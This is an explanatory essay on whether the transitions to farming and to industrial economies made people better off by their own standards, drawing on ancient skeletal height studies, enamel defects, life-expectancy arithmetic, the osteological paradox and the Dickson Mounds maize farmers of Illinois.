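# Were past economic transitions good for the people who lived through them?

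## What it means to judge a transition by people's own standards

Most people who have ever lived supported themselves in one of three ways. Some were foragers (also called hunter-gatherers), who live mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering wild food. Many more farmed or herded animals. Over the last two and a half centuries, a growing share have lived in industrial economies, where people mostly work for wages and buy their food. Historians, economists and anthropologists have long disagreed about whether moving from one way of life to the next made people better off. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from answering different questions about who was better off and by whose standards.

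### Two transitions

Farming began independently in at least eleven regions, and the earliest domestic cereals date to between 12,000 and 11,000 years ago, according to *Let's go fishing* (Ahedo, Zurro and colleagues, 2021). Farming replaced foraging slowly. Wheat, barley and rice could take 2,000 to 4,000 years of cultivation to fix the trait that keeps ripe grain on the stalk, and economies came to depend on domestic plants only millennia after the first ones appeared. In the meantime people combined a few crops or animals with wild food. Such mixtures could last. Of the 1,290 documented societies that Ahedo and colleagues analysed, a quarter had mixed economies.

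Britain's Industrial Revolution is conventionally dated from 1760 to 1840, but Varsity's *Industrial Revolution began 100 years earlier than thought, claims Cambridge research* describes a project that suggests an earlier start. The historian Leigh Shaw-Taylor leads the project, which draws on more than 160 million records. According to the University of Cambridge's *‘Nation of makers’* (2024), the share of working men in agriculture fell from 64% to 42% between 1600 and 1740, before the great mills and steam engines. By 1700 about 42% of men made goods, and half of all manufacturing jobs were in the countryside, where weavers worked at home on wool that merchants supplied. So in many places the factories replaced handwork in cottages more than they replaced farming. In Norfolk, men moved from industry back to farming during the eighteenth century, as the share in industry fell from 63% to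 39% and the share in agriculture rose from 28% to 51%.

### Incumbents, transition generations and later residents

A transition reaches people at different points in their lives. Incumbents are adults already settled in the old economy when the new one arrives. Transition generations are people whose lives fall within the decades or centuries in which the new economy replaces the old. Later residents are born after the new economy is established. A forty-year-old weaver, for example, has a skill that could lose its value. His children may grow up with neither the old trade nor the higher wages that came later, and his great-grandchildren know the old economy only from stories.

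The Ache, foragers in the forests of Paraguay, show how much the answers can differ. *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* (Gurven and Kaplan, 2007) compiles death rates for small societies with little or no modern medicine. When the Ache lived in the forest, their life expectancy at birth was 37 years. Contact with outsiders then brought epidemics, and about 40% of the Ache died within a decade. That was a catastrophe for incumbents and for the children growing up beside them. Yet on the reservations, between 1978 and 1993, life expectancy at birth was 50. Deaths in infancy had risen, but death rates in later childhood and adulthood had dropped to between a quarter and a third of the forest level.

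Gurven and Kaplan attribute most of the gain to fewer killings and fewer forest accidents, with some help from medical care. Part of the earlier violence came from skirmishes with rural Paraguayans, so some of the benefit of joining the new order was probably that people already in it stopped attacking. They also caution against assuming that similar recoveries happened in the distant past, because recent ones often come with vaccination and sanitation, without which health probably gets worse or at best stays the same. A woman who was thirty at contact and survived may have had a safer old age on the reservation after burying much of her family, and we can't tell from a death rate whether she was better off overall.

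These groups barely fit the transition to farming. Where people domesticated their own plants, the transition could take three thousand years, or more than a hundred generations. Probably nobody came of age in one economy and grew old in the other, so there were hardly any incumbents. There were incumbents where farmers arrived from elsewhere, and where states or missions settled foragers in the twentieth century, which is why most direct testimony about giving up foraging is recent.

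### Evidence of what people valued

Judging a transition by people's own standards means judging it by what they valued, as shown by their words, their free choices and the outcomes they sought. Modern readers' reactions, such as horror at life without dentists or nostalgia for life in the forest, do not count.

The most direct evidence is what people said, in sources such as letters, autobiographies, petitions and interviews. Its main weakness is selection. People who died early or never learned to write left nothing, the first farmers left no words, and those who did speak often spoke to a missionary, an employer or an official with an interest in the answer. Complaints can also coexist with large gains. Gurven and Kaplan report that settled !Kung, a foraging people of the Kalahari, often complained, presumably with reason, about scarce meat and changed rules of sharing, while their survival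 improved at every age. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the records for the settled group have gaps.

Where people were free to leave, their choices are good evidence of what they preferred, as when foragers try farm work and go back to the forest, or villagers keep moving to a mill town after their cousins have described it to them. But a choice ranks only the options available. A weaver who enters a factory after the price of handwoven cloth has collapsed shows that he prefers the factory to destitution, but not how the factory compares with his trade as it was when he learned it. One family's choice can also make the alternative worse for others. Each field that a household clears leaves less game for its neighbours, so every step may be voluntary and still lead to a result that few of them wanted. People also choose in ignorance, which is one reason why, as the Stanford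 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in discussing preferences, few people think that satisfying just any preference makes a person better off.

Satisfaction surveys ask people to rate their own lives, which lets researchers compare thousands of people on one scale. They exist only for recent decades, so they do not cover the first mill hands or the first farmers. Their main weakness is that people get used to their circumstances. Philosophers call the underlying problem adaptive preference, meaning a preference that has adjusted to what a person can get or is used to. The philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), illustrates this with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes only because he cannot have them, yet if satisfied wants are all that matters, keeping the grapes from him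 does him no harm.

It is unclear how common adaptive preferences are. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns compares definitions and reviews some of the evidence. Elster's definition concerns only the process by which a want changes. The philosopher Serene Khader also requires that the preference conflict with the person's basic flourishing, and that the person would not have formed it in better conditions. Khader's test therefore applies an outside standard, though a minimal one, which is in tension with judging people's lives by their own standards. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's study of British people born in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education did so. She also cites David Clark, who found only limited support for adaptation in research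 on poor countries. Following Khader, she warns that outsiders may mistake a lack of options, or a deliberate trade-off, for an adaptive preference.

Because people adapt, contentment alone tends to favour whichever economic order they grew up in. People born after a transition may like supermarkets and offices because they have known nothing else, and people who lived before it may have liked the village for the same reason. The comparisons that deserve the most weight come from people who lived under both orders and remained free to go back, but such people are usually scarce.

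A transition can also be judged by outcomes that almost everyone seeks: living children, enough food, rest, and freedom from pain and coercion. Some of these leave traces even where nobody wrote anything down. Judging by such outcomes resembles the capability approach in philosophy, which looks at the "doings and beings" open to people, such as being well nourished or educated (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Capability Approach*). Martha Nussbaum argued in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that any such list has to treat some desires as more central than others. The main weakness is that these outcomes are hard to weigh against each other. If a household works longer hours but raises five children instead of three, measuring both changes does not show which mattered more to it.

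### What bones, death rates and wages measure

Adult height reflects how much energy a child's body could spend on growing, which is roughly the food it got minus what illness and labour used up. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (Wells and Stock, 2020) treats growth as one of four uses of a limited energy supply, along with reproduction, upkeep of the body, and defence against infection and predators. A shorter population may have eaten worse or fought more disease on the same food. Heredity also affects height, accounting for an estimated 60% of the variation among Gambian families and 81% among European twins in the studies that Wells and Stock collect. Comparing grandparents with their own grandchildren is therefore safer than comparing one people with another that took over its land.

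Illness and poor feeding, mostly in childhood, can leave lasting marks in bone and teeth called skeletal stress markers. Typical ones are grooves in the tooth enamel, where growth stopped for a while, and pitted bone in the roof of the eye sockets. Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers*, found that such lesions predict signs of immune function in adults, which helps link marks on ancient bone to the health of living people. However, a healed mark belongs to someone who survived. Specialists call this difficulty the osteological paradox, and McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026) re-examine it in *From Optimism to Opportunity*.

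Life expectancy at birth is the average length of life of newborns who face the death rates of a given time and place. It is easy to mistake it for the age at which adults died. Take the Hadza, foragers in northern Tanzania. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* gives their life expectancy as 35.5 years for women and 30.8 for men, or about 33 for both together. Gurven and Kaplan put it at 34. On their figures, 57% of Hadza children reached the age of fifteen, and those who did lived another 42.5 years on average. For a hundred newborns the arithmetic is this:

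| | Number | Average age at death | Years lived in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died before 15 | 43 | just under 3 | about 120 |
| Reached 15 | 57 | 57.5 | about 3,280 |
| All newborns | 100 | 34 | 3,400 |

Very few of these foragers died at or near 33, and the most common age of death for adults was 76. If half of the children who died had survived, life expectancy would have risen from 34 to about 46, even with adult risks unchanged. In societies like these, differences in life expectancy mostly reflect how many children died. Sweden in the 1750s, a kingdom of farmers, also had a life expectancy of 34, and 60% of its children reached fifteen.

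The real wage is a wage measured by the goods it can buy. If a labourer's pay rises from 10 shillings a week to 12 while his family's usual bread, fuel, rent and cloth also go up by a fifth, his real wage has not changed. The measure covers only people who earn wages, and it leaves out hours, danger and conditions in the town. It can also miss what the rest of the household earns. Shaw-Taylor estimates that between 60% and 80% of adult women were in the British labour force in 1760, compared with 43% in 1851, after textile work had moved out of the home. A husband's real wage could rise over those years while his family's income stayed the same.

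### Average and total welfare

Population growth complicates all of these measures. Wells and Stock start from the puzzle that early farming populations grew while markers of their health deteriorated. The growth came mainly from shorter gaps between births, which more than made up for any rise in deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 foragers each have a life worth 10 on some scale, and that 5,000 farmers later live on the same land with lives worth 7. Average welfare has fallen by 30%, while total welfare has risen from 10,000 to 35,000.

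Whether a transition was good for the people who lived through it is mostly a question about averages, taken separately for each group. Total welfare also counts the existence of the extra 4,000 people as a benefit, but philosophers dispute whether it is one, and skeletal evidence cannot settle the dispute. The extra people can still count in a less contentious way, because parents who wanted more living children and got them gained by their own standards, whatever one thinks about the value of additional lives. This gain depends on how many children survived, which a higher birth rate alone does not establish.

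The writer Holden Karnofsky, in *Has Life Gotten Better?*, plotted his own guess at average quality of life against years and against the cumulative number of people who have lived. In the first chart, the long period before farming, about which researchers know little, takes up nearly the whole width. In the second, most of the change falls in the last few hundred years. He guesses that life got noticeably worse when farming began and rapidly better after the Industrial Revolution. The curve is rough, as he says, and rests mostly on income per person. He raised the figures for the period before farming by treating a nomadic, egalitarian life as worth a fourfold increase in income, which he calls somewhat arbitrary.

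Many people now object to a successor society, a future in which AI systems do most of the work, make most of the decisions and may be most of the inhabitants. The economist Robin Hanson argues that people settled in an old order are generally poor judges of the next one. Is he right, or do today's objections deserve more weight than those of past foragers and hand weavers?

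## The first farmers of Southwest Asia and Europe: what their skeletons show

In 1984 the anthropologists Mark Cohen and George Armelagos published *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, a collection of studies of ancient skeletons. Health had declined in 19 of the 21 societies that took up farming, which undermined the idea that populations boomed after the start of farming because farmers were healthier than foragers. *Stature and robusticity during the agricultural transition* (Mummert, Esche and colleagues, 2011), which Armelagos co-wrote, reviewed the evidence on height published since then. Most studies found that people became shorter as they relied more on crops, and the pattern appeared in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. The usual explanations were seasonal hunger, dependence on a single crop that lacked essential nutrients, crop blights, inequality, and infections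 that spread in denser settlements.

Some of the reported losses in height were large. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that early farmers in western Europe were shorter than the foragers before them by about 8 cm among women and 14 cm among men. In the eastern Mediterranean, the estimated losses were 11 cm among women and 8 cm among men.

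Heredity also affects height, so these comparisons are a safe guide to health only if the farmers descended from the foragers, and in Europe they mostly didn't. Farming spread there largely with migrants whose ancestors had lived in Anatolia, in today's Turkey. Cox, Nicklisch and colleagues estimate in *Socio-cultural practices may have affected sex differences in stature* that western European foragers contributed about 1% of the ancestry of the first farmers in northern Central Europe, 4% in southern Central Europe, 5% in the Balkans and 11% around the Mediterranean. The farmers may simply have inherited a shorter stature.

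### Measured height and expected height

Marciniak and colleagues tried to separate the effects of heredity from those of health by studying 167 adults from Europe for whom they had both long bones and DNA. These people lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. Only 23 were foragers from before farming: eight from the Upper Palaeolithic (the later part of the last Ice Age) and 15 from the Mesolithic (between the Ice Age and the arrival of farming). Another 46 came from the Neolithic, when farming began, and 98 from the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages.

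Neolithic women averaged 151.0 cm in height, compared with 157.3 cm for the earlier forager women, and Neolithic men averaged 164.5 cm, compared with 168.6 cm for the forager men. These heights are estimates based on the length of the long bones.

Next they gave each person a polygenic score, which adds up the effects of many genetic variants on a trait. A typical variant is worth a millimetre or two of height, and researchers estimate the effects by comparing hundreds of thousands of living people, in this case Europeans. Marciniak and colleagues then fitted a line through all 167 people that predicts height from sex and score, and took what was left over:

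residual = measured height − height expected from sex and score

Foragers averaged 1.96 cm taller than expected and Neolithic people 1.87 cm shorter, a difference of 3.82 cm (the averages are rounded). A height below expectation may reflect hunger or illness in childhood, but the shortfall also includes measurement error and any inherited influence that the genetic score misses. The score misses most of that influence, since it accounted for only about 8% of the variation in height among these skeletons, while heredity accounts for most of the variation among living people.

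To catch more of the heredity, they ran the analysis again with four extra variables that summarise each person's ancestry across the whole genome.

| What the model takes into account | Neolithic people against earlier foragers | Neolithic people against later farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Sex only | about 4 cm shorter (P = 0.012) | 2 to 5 cm shorter (P = 0.046) |
| Sex and polygenic score | 3.82 cm shorter (P = 0.040) | 2.21 cm shorter (P = 0.068) |
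| Sex, score and ancestry | 2.82 cm shorter (P = 0.12) | 0.38 cm shorter (P = 0.74) |

The P-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the groups did not really differ. Researchers conventionally call values below 0.05 significant, and adding ancestry moves the main result from just below that line to above it. This does not mean that the shortfall was genetic. The estimate shrank by about a quarter, and it was already very imprecise. The P-values imply a margin of error of roughly 3.6 cm either way in both versions. Without ancestry, the result is therefore compatible with anything from almost no shortfall to one of more than 7 cm. With ancestry, the range runs from a slight gain to a loss of 6 cm. Such wide ranges are almost unavoidable with only 23 foragers.

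Marciniak and colleagues describe the ancestry step as an overcorrection, because the ancestry variables and the score partly count the same genes twice. Farming and the new ancestry also reached most of Europe together, so no statistical model can fully separate their effects. A model that removes whatever varies with ancestry will probably remove some of the effect of farming too. The true figure for this sample plausibly lies between those in the second and third rows.

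The last column matters as much as the middle one because most of Europeans' apparent recovery in height after the Neolithic disappears after the ancestry step. From about 5,000 years ago, herders from the Eurasian steppe moved into Central and Western Europe, and they may have brought genes for greater height. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, which draws on more than 1,600 ancient genomes, likewise links today's height differences between northern and southern Europe to steppe ancestry. Later farmers may have been taller partly because they had different ancestors, and only partly because they had better childhoods.

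The skeletal stress markers in the same sample are inconclusive. Of the 18 Neolithic people whose skulls and teeth were complete enough to check for all three kinds of marker, 14 had at least one, compared with 10 of 18 in the Copper Age and 12 of 13 in the Bronze Age. Only five foragers could be checked, which is too few for a comparison. People with markers were about 0.9 cm shorter than expected relative to people without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Height and stress markers therefore seem to reflect partly different things. By the Bronze Age people had regained height, but most of those checked still had at least one marker.

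### Which foragers to compare with

Results of this kind depend heavily on which foragers the farmers are compared with. *Genetic contributions to variation in human stature in prehistoric Europe* (Cox, Ruff and colleagues, 2019) compares the heights of 1,159 skeletons with the polygenic scores of 1,071 ancient people. Only 12 individuals appear in both sets, so the method can't match a person's height to that person's own genes, but it covers many more skeletons, including 93 Mesolithic and 221 Neolithic ones. Height and score both stayed flat between the Mesolithic and the Neolithic. The large fall in height came much earlier. Men averaged about 174 cm in the early Upper Palaeolithic, more than 25,000 years ago, and about 164 cm in the Mesolithic, before rising to about 167 cm by the Bronze Age. The first farmers were therefore shorter than Ice Age mammoth hunters but about as tall as the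 last foragers.

Height also varied with location among foragers, sometimes by more than most estimates of farming's effect. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock 2016) compares Neolithic farmers with foragers from the Iron Gates, a gorge on the Danube in Serbia. The Iron Gates men averaged 171 cm, about 7 cm more than the European Mesolithic average above and nearly 8 cm more than the farmers. But these foragers lived in large, fairly permanent settlements beside a river full of fish, and Macintosh and colleagues say they were not typical. Even within the gorge, women at Vlasac were significantly taller than women at Lepenski Vir, three kilometres away, where people had more contact with farmers.

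Genetic scores for height do not give a neutral baseline either. According to *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia*, European foragers were genetically tall and predicted height dropped sharply when farming arrived. In the later study of early farmers by Cox and colleagues, one version of the score ranked western foragers as genetically the shortest of the groups examined, while another, built from comparisons between modern siblings, ranked them the tallest. Comparing siblings removes some errors that arise when ancestry and living conditions vary together, but it is less precise. Claims about the inherited height of people who died 8,000 years ago should therefore carry a wide margin of error.

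*Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence* (Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues, November 2025) is the largest study to match bones and genomes person by person. The group, which again included Samantha Cox, measured the thighbones of 659 people from western Eurasia whose genomes were already available. Neolithic people were only modestly shorter than Mesolithic people, and the gap was at least partly genetic. This result deserves the most weight for Europe as a whole, because the sample is about four times as large as that of Marciniak and colleagues and thighbone length avoids some of the error that comes from converting bones into heights. Farming may still have reduced children's growth, probably by a centimetre or two on average, but the losses of 8 to 14 cm in the older literature now seem to reflect differences between peoples more than effects of farming.

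### Region by region

Farming came to Europe mostly from elsewhere, so Europe may be a poor guide to places where people domesticated their own plants. Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, estimated height for 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions. They sorted the skeletons by date rather than cultural label, because people whom archaeologists call "Neolithic" might farm in one place and still mostly hunt in another. Across all regions combined, height was already falling before farming and was lowest between 8,000 and 6,000 years ago. The trends differ greatly between regions. The verdicts in the last column also draw on the other studies in this section.

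| Region | Adult height in Stock and colleagues | Likely effect of farming on children's growth |
|---|---|---|
| Levant | Men shorter from 20,000 to 9,000 years ago, then stable; women stable | Little sign of harm after farming was established |
| China | Stable, except that women became shorter after 3,000 years ago | Little sign of harm |
| South Asia | Falling in both sexes over the last 10,000 years | Probably harmful, though migration may explain part of the fall |
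| Nile Valley | Variable, with no long-term trend | Unclear |
| Southern Europe | Falling from 10,000 to 6,000 years ago, then stable | Some harm likely, on top of an older decline |
| Central Europe | Rising between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago | Harm likely in some places, especially to girls |
| Northern Europe | Rising from 7,000 years ago | No sign of harm on average |

The Levant, the lands along the eastern Mediterranean, is the most important case because farming began there earliest. Stock and colleagues describe body size there as stable, which is fair for the period after 9,000 years ago, when farming villages were well established. But men had become significantly shorter over the previous 11,000 years. In that period the Natufians, from about 14,500 years ago, built in stone and ground large amounts of wild grain, and people later began to cultivate cereals. If settling down and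 living on grain slowed boys' growth, some of the harm came before the crops were domestic, and a comparison of foragers with farmers would miss it.

People in China also domesticated local plants, including millet from about 10,000 years ago. Stock and colleagues suggest that several things protected growth in both regions: the crops suited the local environment, the population stayed largely the same, and families kept hunting and gathering for a very long time. Hunting and gathering would have made a bad harvest less dangerous, because people still knew where to find other food.

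South Asia provides the sharpest contrast. *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* reports that bone length fell by 1.2 standard deviations between Mesolithic foragers and the populations that followed the arrival of farming. That would make a man's thighbone about 3.6 cm shorter and reduce his height by considerably more. Over the last 5,000 years, bone length fell by a further 0.22 standard deviations per thousand years, or about 1.1 in total. Many people in later farming societies were therefore worse off than the generations who lived through the transition, at least in how well they grew. Crops, and probably people, reached the subcontinent from several directions, and nobody has yet matched enough ancient DNA to these bones to separate the effects of farming from those of migration.

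In Italy and the islands around it, farming arrived quickly, about 8,100 years ago. In *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues (2023) combined 361 height estimates with 5,263 radiocarbon dates, using the number of dated sites as a rough measure of population. Height had been falling slowly since the Ice Age. The decline steepened around 9,000 years ago, nearly a millennium before the first farms, and height reached its lowest point about 6,500 years ago. Population jumped when farming arrived, peaked about 7,500 years ago and then shrank for a thousand years.

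Chemical traces of diet in the bones, which reflect broad sources of protein, show no clear shift when farming began. A sudden collapse in food quality is therefore less likely to be the main cause, though these traces reveal little about vitamins or months when food was short. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that early farmers' bodies diverted energy from growth to fighting infection and bearing more children.

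### Daughters and sons in Central Europe

An average for all farmers can hide differences within a household. The first farmers of Central Europe, known as the Linearbandkeramik culture, settled on fertile soils from about 7,500 years ago. Those in the north lived near the northern limit for growing their wheat, barley and peas. Cox and colleagues combined evidence from bones, teeth, diet and DNA for this period to compare people north and south of the fiftieth parallel, which runs close to Prague and Frankfurt.

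Men's thighbones were about equally long in both areas. Women's were 2 cm shorter in the north, although the polygenic scores did not predict a difference between the areas or between the sexes. More than half of the northerners had grooves in their tooth enamel, compared with about a fifth of the southerners, and the grooves were equally common in boys and girls. So childhood was harder in the north for both sexes, though only the women were shorter there.

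Hardship seems to have stunted northern girls more than boys, the reverse of the usual pattern. Northern men had thighbones about 14% longer than women's, while in most living populations men are 6 to 8% taller than women. Cox and colleagues found gaps of 10% or more in only a few modern populations, in India and the United Arab Emirates, where many parents prefer sons. They infer that early farming families in the north favoured boys, for instance by giving them more food or care after an illness, so that boys caught up and girls did not.

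This reading is plausible but indirect. The diet evidence comes from adult ribs, which reflect diet in the last years of life rather than in childhood, and it shows no clear difference between men and women. If the inference is right, daughters suffered the worst effects of farming at its northern margin, partly because of how families shared food and care.

This inequality didn't begin with farming, though. The Iron Gates foragers had the largest gap between the sexes of any group Macintosh and colleagues studied, with men on average 28% heavier than women.

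### Milk and the northern exception

Northern Europeans grew taller during the same millennia, and milk is the leading explanation. Young children produce lactase, the enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, but most people lose it after early childhood. Some carry a genetic variant that lets them produce it for life, a trait called lactase persistence. Crops were unreliable in the north, so people relied more on their herds, and the variant spread there between about 6,000 and 2,000 years ago.

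Stock and colleagues propose that people who could drink fresh milk got extra energy from it, along with a growth factor that making cheese or yogurt destroys. They call this the Lactase Growth Hypothesis. It fits the regional pattern of heights fairly well, but the dates less well. Scandinavian men gained most of their height between 7,000 and 4,000 years ago, but selection for the genetic variant that lets adults digest fresh milk was strongest after 3,000 years ago. In the eastern Baltic, height began to rise about 6,000 years ago, some 2,000 years before people there farmed on a large scale. In Britain, where farmers from the continent replaced the foragers, height barely changed. Something else must have contributed to the early gains, perhaps migration, less disease or a mixed diet of game, fish and dairy.

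The 2025 study is a more direct test because it compares people with and without the variant. Micó Pérez and colleagues found that the variant added 0.20 standard deviations to height in ancient people, or a little over a centimetre. In living people it has no association with height. The most likely reason for the difference is that ancient children often did not have enough to eat, and milk makes little difference to a child who does. This evidence suggests that milk made up for some of the shortfall among early farmers.

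Few people chose this remedy. The variant became common over many generations because its carriers left more surviving children than people without it. Later residents of northern Europe benefited, partly because people who lacked the variant had died or had no children.

### How long recovery took

Macintosh and colleagues followed 407 adults in Central and Southeast Europe from about 7100 BC to AD 850. These are their average heights:

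| Period | Men (cm) | Women (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Late Mesolithic foragers, Iron Gates | 171.2 | 157.5 |
| Neolithic | 163.4 | 152.0 |
| Bronze Age | 164.6 | 154.4 |
| Iron Age | 163.5 | 152.8 |
| Early Middle Ages | 166.6 | 158.5 |

They describe this as gradual improvement over some 6,000 years of farming, mostly among women, but the trend was uneven. Both sexes did worse in the Iron Age, and men's height never changed significantly after the Neolithic. Women's height rose significantly only in the last period, and that sample is 23 women from a single cemetery in Lower Austria. Other measures give slow improvement more support. By the Bronze Age women were heavier and had longer shins relative to their thighs, both signs of better growth, though steppe migration may also explain some of this. Even if they are right, recovery took more than two hundred generations, too long to help anyone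 alive in the Neolithic.

The largest height study so far, published in November 2026, covers 18,457 adults from 783 sites in Europe and Asia over the last 7,000 years. According to *Ancient Human Height Didn't Track Technology* (2026), better technology was associated with denser populations but not with taller people. Economists expect this in a Malthusian economy, where population growth absorbs extra output and average living standards return to a low level. Avi Blizovsky reports on the Israeli science site Hayadan (2026) that average height fell in most regions from the early Middle Ages to the late nineteenth century.

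Some of the trends look too steep to take literally. Japanese women's estimated height fell by 10.7 cm per thousand years between AD 500 and 1900, or 15 cm in total, while the change among Japanese men was not significant. Seven thousand years ago, men in Southeast Asia averaged 1.78 m, but by the nineteenth century they averaged little over 1.60 m, as ABC Color's *La estatura, el reflejo de la salud y la nutrición en Europa* (2026) reports. Migration could account for part of that fall, as it does in Europe. The broad finding that farmers born four thousand years after the first harvest were not reliably taller than the first farmers is more secure than any single trend.

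### What height leaves out

Marciniak calls height a "snapshot of a very dynamic and very nuanced process" in Archaeology's *Don't Give an Inch*. It bears on whether people had enough food and healthy children, which almost everyone wants. Neolithic villagers would not have minded being 2 cm shorter than foragers who died centuries earlier, but they may have minded the hunger and fever behind the loss. An average loss of 2 cm could mean that every child grew up slightly short, which hardly anyone would have felt, or that one child in five lost 10 cm to repeated hunger and illness while the others grew normally. The published averages do not distinguish between these possibilities.

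Adults stop growing by about twenty, so height cannot show how the arrival of farming affected people who were already adults. If a thirty-year-old forager on the Danube saw the first farmers arrive, her height would not reflect what they did to her life, whether through trade, marriage, violence or the loss of a fishing ground. Only her children's height could reflect the change. Adult skeletons also leave out the children who died, so the osteological paradox applies to height as well as to healed marks.

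Height does not measure most of what makes an adult's life good or bad. It leaves out the hours spent grinding grain and the security of having enough food stored for winter. It also leaves out whether people could walk away from a bully, how many of their brothers and sisters lived nearby, and whether parents welcomed the larger families that came with farming.

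## The maize farmers of Dickson Mounds, Illinois: do more damaged bones mean worse lives?

Archaeologists think that the people already living around Dickson Mounds, a burial site near Lewistown, Illinois, took up maize themselves. This makes it much easier to tell what farming did to their bodies than in Europe, where most of the first farmers were newcomers. The evidence also includes grooves in tooth enamel and signs of infection in bone, which depend much less on heredity than height does. Goodman (1989), in *Dental Enamel Hypoplasias in Prehistoric Populations*, puts the number of skeletons at more than 3,000, of which archaeologists have excavated nearly a third.

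The anthropologists Alan Goodman, John Lallo, George Armelagos and Jerome Rose studied the skeletons from Dickson Mounds. Their chapter in Cohen and Armelagos's 1984 collection made the site a standard example of farming damaging health. In 1992 another group argued that bones like these could just as well come from a population whose health had improved.

### From seasonal camps to a walled town

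Between about 950 and 1050, some 75 to 125 foragers lived around the site, moving between seasonal camps and eating a wide range of wild plants and animals. *Paleoepidemiology of Infectious Disease in the Dickson Mounds Population* (Lallo, Armelagos and Rose, 1978) reports that by about 1200, 400 to 500 people lived all year in a village beside the mounds and added maize to what they hunted and gathered. They had come under the influence of Cahokia, a large town 180 km to the south. In the following century, people lived in hamlets around a local centre of perhaps 900 to 1,400 inhabitants, with a ceremonial mound, a plaza and a palisade. By then the population was about ten times that of the foragers.

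Lallo and colleagues had no direct measurements of diet. They inferred the heavy reliance on maize from the size of the population, since so many people could hardly have kept eating as much wild food per head. They took the palisade as a sign of warfare and competition for farmland. The change took around 250 years, or ten generations, far less time than it took in the places where people first domesticated crops.

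### Teeth, bones and ages at death

Goodman, Armelagos and Rose (1980), in *Enamel Hypoplasias as Indicators of Stress in Three Prehistoric Populations from Illinois*, found at least one groove or pit in the tooth enamel of 45% of the foragers, 60% of the transition generations and 80% of the maize farmers. The groups were small (20, 45 and 46 people), so the rise from foragers to farmers could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 60 percentage points. Men and women had similar rates. The defects tended to recur at yearly intervals, which suggests a bad season every year.

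Enamel forms in a known order, so the position of a groove shows roughly how old the child was when growth stopped. Most grooves formed between the ages of two and four, which led Goodman to suspect that weaning food was the cause. According to a survey that Lallo and colleagues cite, 95% of the historically recorded Native American societies that farmed maize weaned their children on maize alone, and maize is low in protein.

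For infection and death, Lallo and colleagues combined the foragers with the transition generations and compared them with the maize farmers:

| | Foragers and transition generations | Maize farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Skeletons with bone infection, all ages | 31% of 351 | 67% of 221 |
| Skeletons with bone infection, under 15 | 27% of 125 | 67% of 110 |
| Shinbones with infection | 26% of 353 | 84% of 194 |
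| Shinbones with severe infection | 2% | 20% |
| Pitted skull bone, under 15 | 26% | 52% |
| Burials of infants under one | 13% | 22% |
| Burials of people under 20 | 43% | 60% |
| Life expectancy at birth, assuming a stable population | 26 years | 18.5 years |

The team read pitted skull bone as a sign of poor nutrition, particularly iron-deficiency anaemia. Goodman's later summary gives some higher figures, with 81% rather than 67% for infection among the farmers' children, although it cites the 1978 paper, and 64% rather than 52% for pitted skulls. The 1978 figures are safer to use because that paper prints the counts behind most of them.

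### The osteological paradox

James Wood, George Milner, Henry Harpending and Kenneth Weiss published *The Osteological Paradox* in 1992. Researchers have cited it more than 2,500 times, though McFadden and colleagues complain that many mention it in passing without changing how they work.

The ten-year-olds buried in a cemetery are the ones who died at that age, and they were probably sicker than those who lived. Infected bones are therefore likely to be more common among them than they were among living ten-year-olds, by an unknown margin. People also differ in frailty, meaning their risk of death compared with others of the same age, and much of this difference leaves no trace on the skeleton. An unmarked skeleton may belong to a child who never fell seriously ill, or to one so weak that her first fever killed her within days, before the illness could mark her bones or teeth.

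Because of this, a healthier village can leave more marked skeletons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the same fever strikes two villages, and that children in the downstream village are better fed:

| | Upstream village | Downstream village |
|---|---|---|
| Children at age three | 100 | 100 |
| Catch the fever | 60 | 60 |
| Die before a groove can form | 40 | 10 |
| Survive with a groove in the enamel | 20 | 50 |
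| Reach adulthood | 60 | 90 |
| Adults with a groove | 33% | 56% |

An archaeologist who looked only at adult teeth would conclude that the downstream children had worse health, though 30 more of them survived.

Birth rates cause a separate problem, because they affect the ages of the dead even when the chances of survival stay the same. Imagine two more villages where 40 of every 100 newborns die at two and the other 60 die at fifty. Both now have 100 births a year, but that number has always been the same in one village and has doubled over the past fifty years in the other. This year, the stable village buries about 40 small children and 60 fifty-year-olds. The growing village also buries about 40 small children, but only 30 fifty-year-olds, because half as many babies were born there fifty years ago. The average age at death is about 31 in the stable village and 23 in the growing one,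 though a newborn's prospects are identical in both.

### Could births alone explain the Dickson figures?

Since the population around Dickson Mounds was growing, the life expectancy of 18.5 years is almost certainly too low. The counts that Lallo and colleagues published allow a rough correction. In a population that grows at a steady annual rate r,

burials at age x ∝ (newborns who will die at age x) × e^(−rx)

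so multiplying each count by e^(rx) removes the effect of growth. If the farmers' numbers grew by 1% a year, their life expectancy at birth was about 22 years. If they grew by 2%, it was about 25. Closing the whole gap with the earlier people would take growth of about 2.2% a year, which doubles a population every 32 years.

Actual growth was much slower, since a tenfold increase over 250 years is about 0.9% a year, and some of it probably came from people moving in. The earlier population was also growing, so its life expectancy needs correcting too. If both populations grew 1% a year, the estimates are about 30 years for the earlier people and 22 for the farmers, a gap as wide as before the correction. Higher birth rates therefore probably explain some of the increase in young burials, but not all of it.

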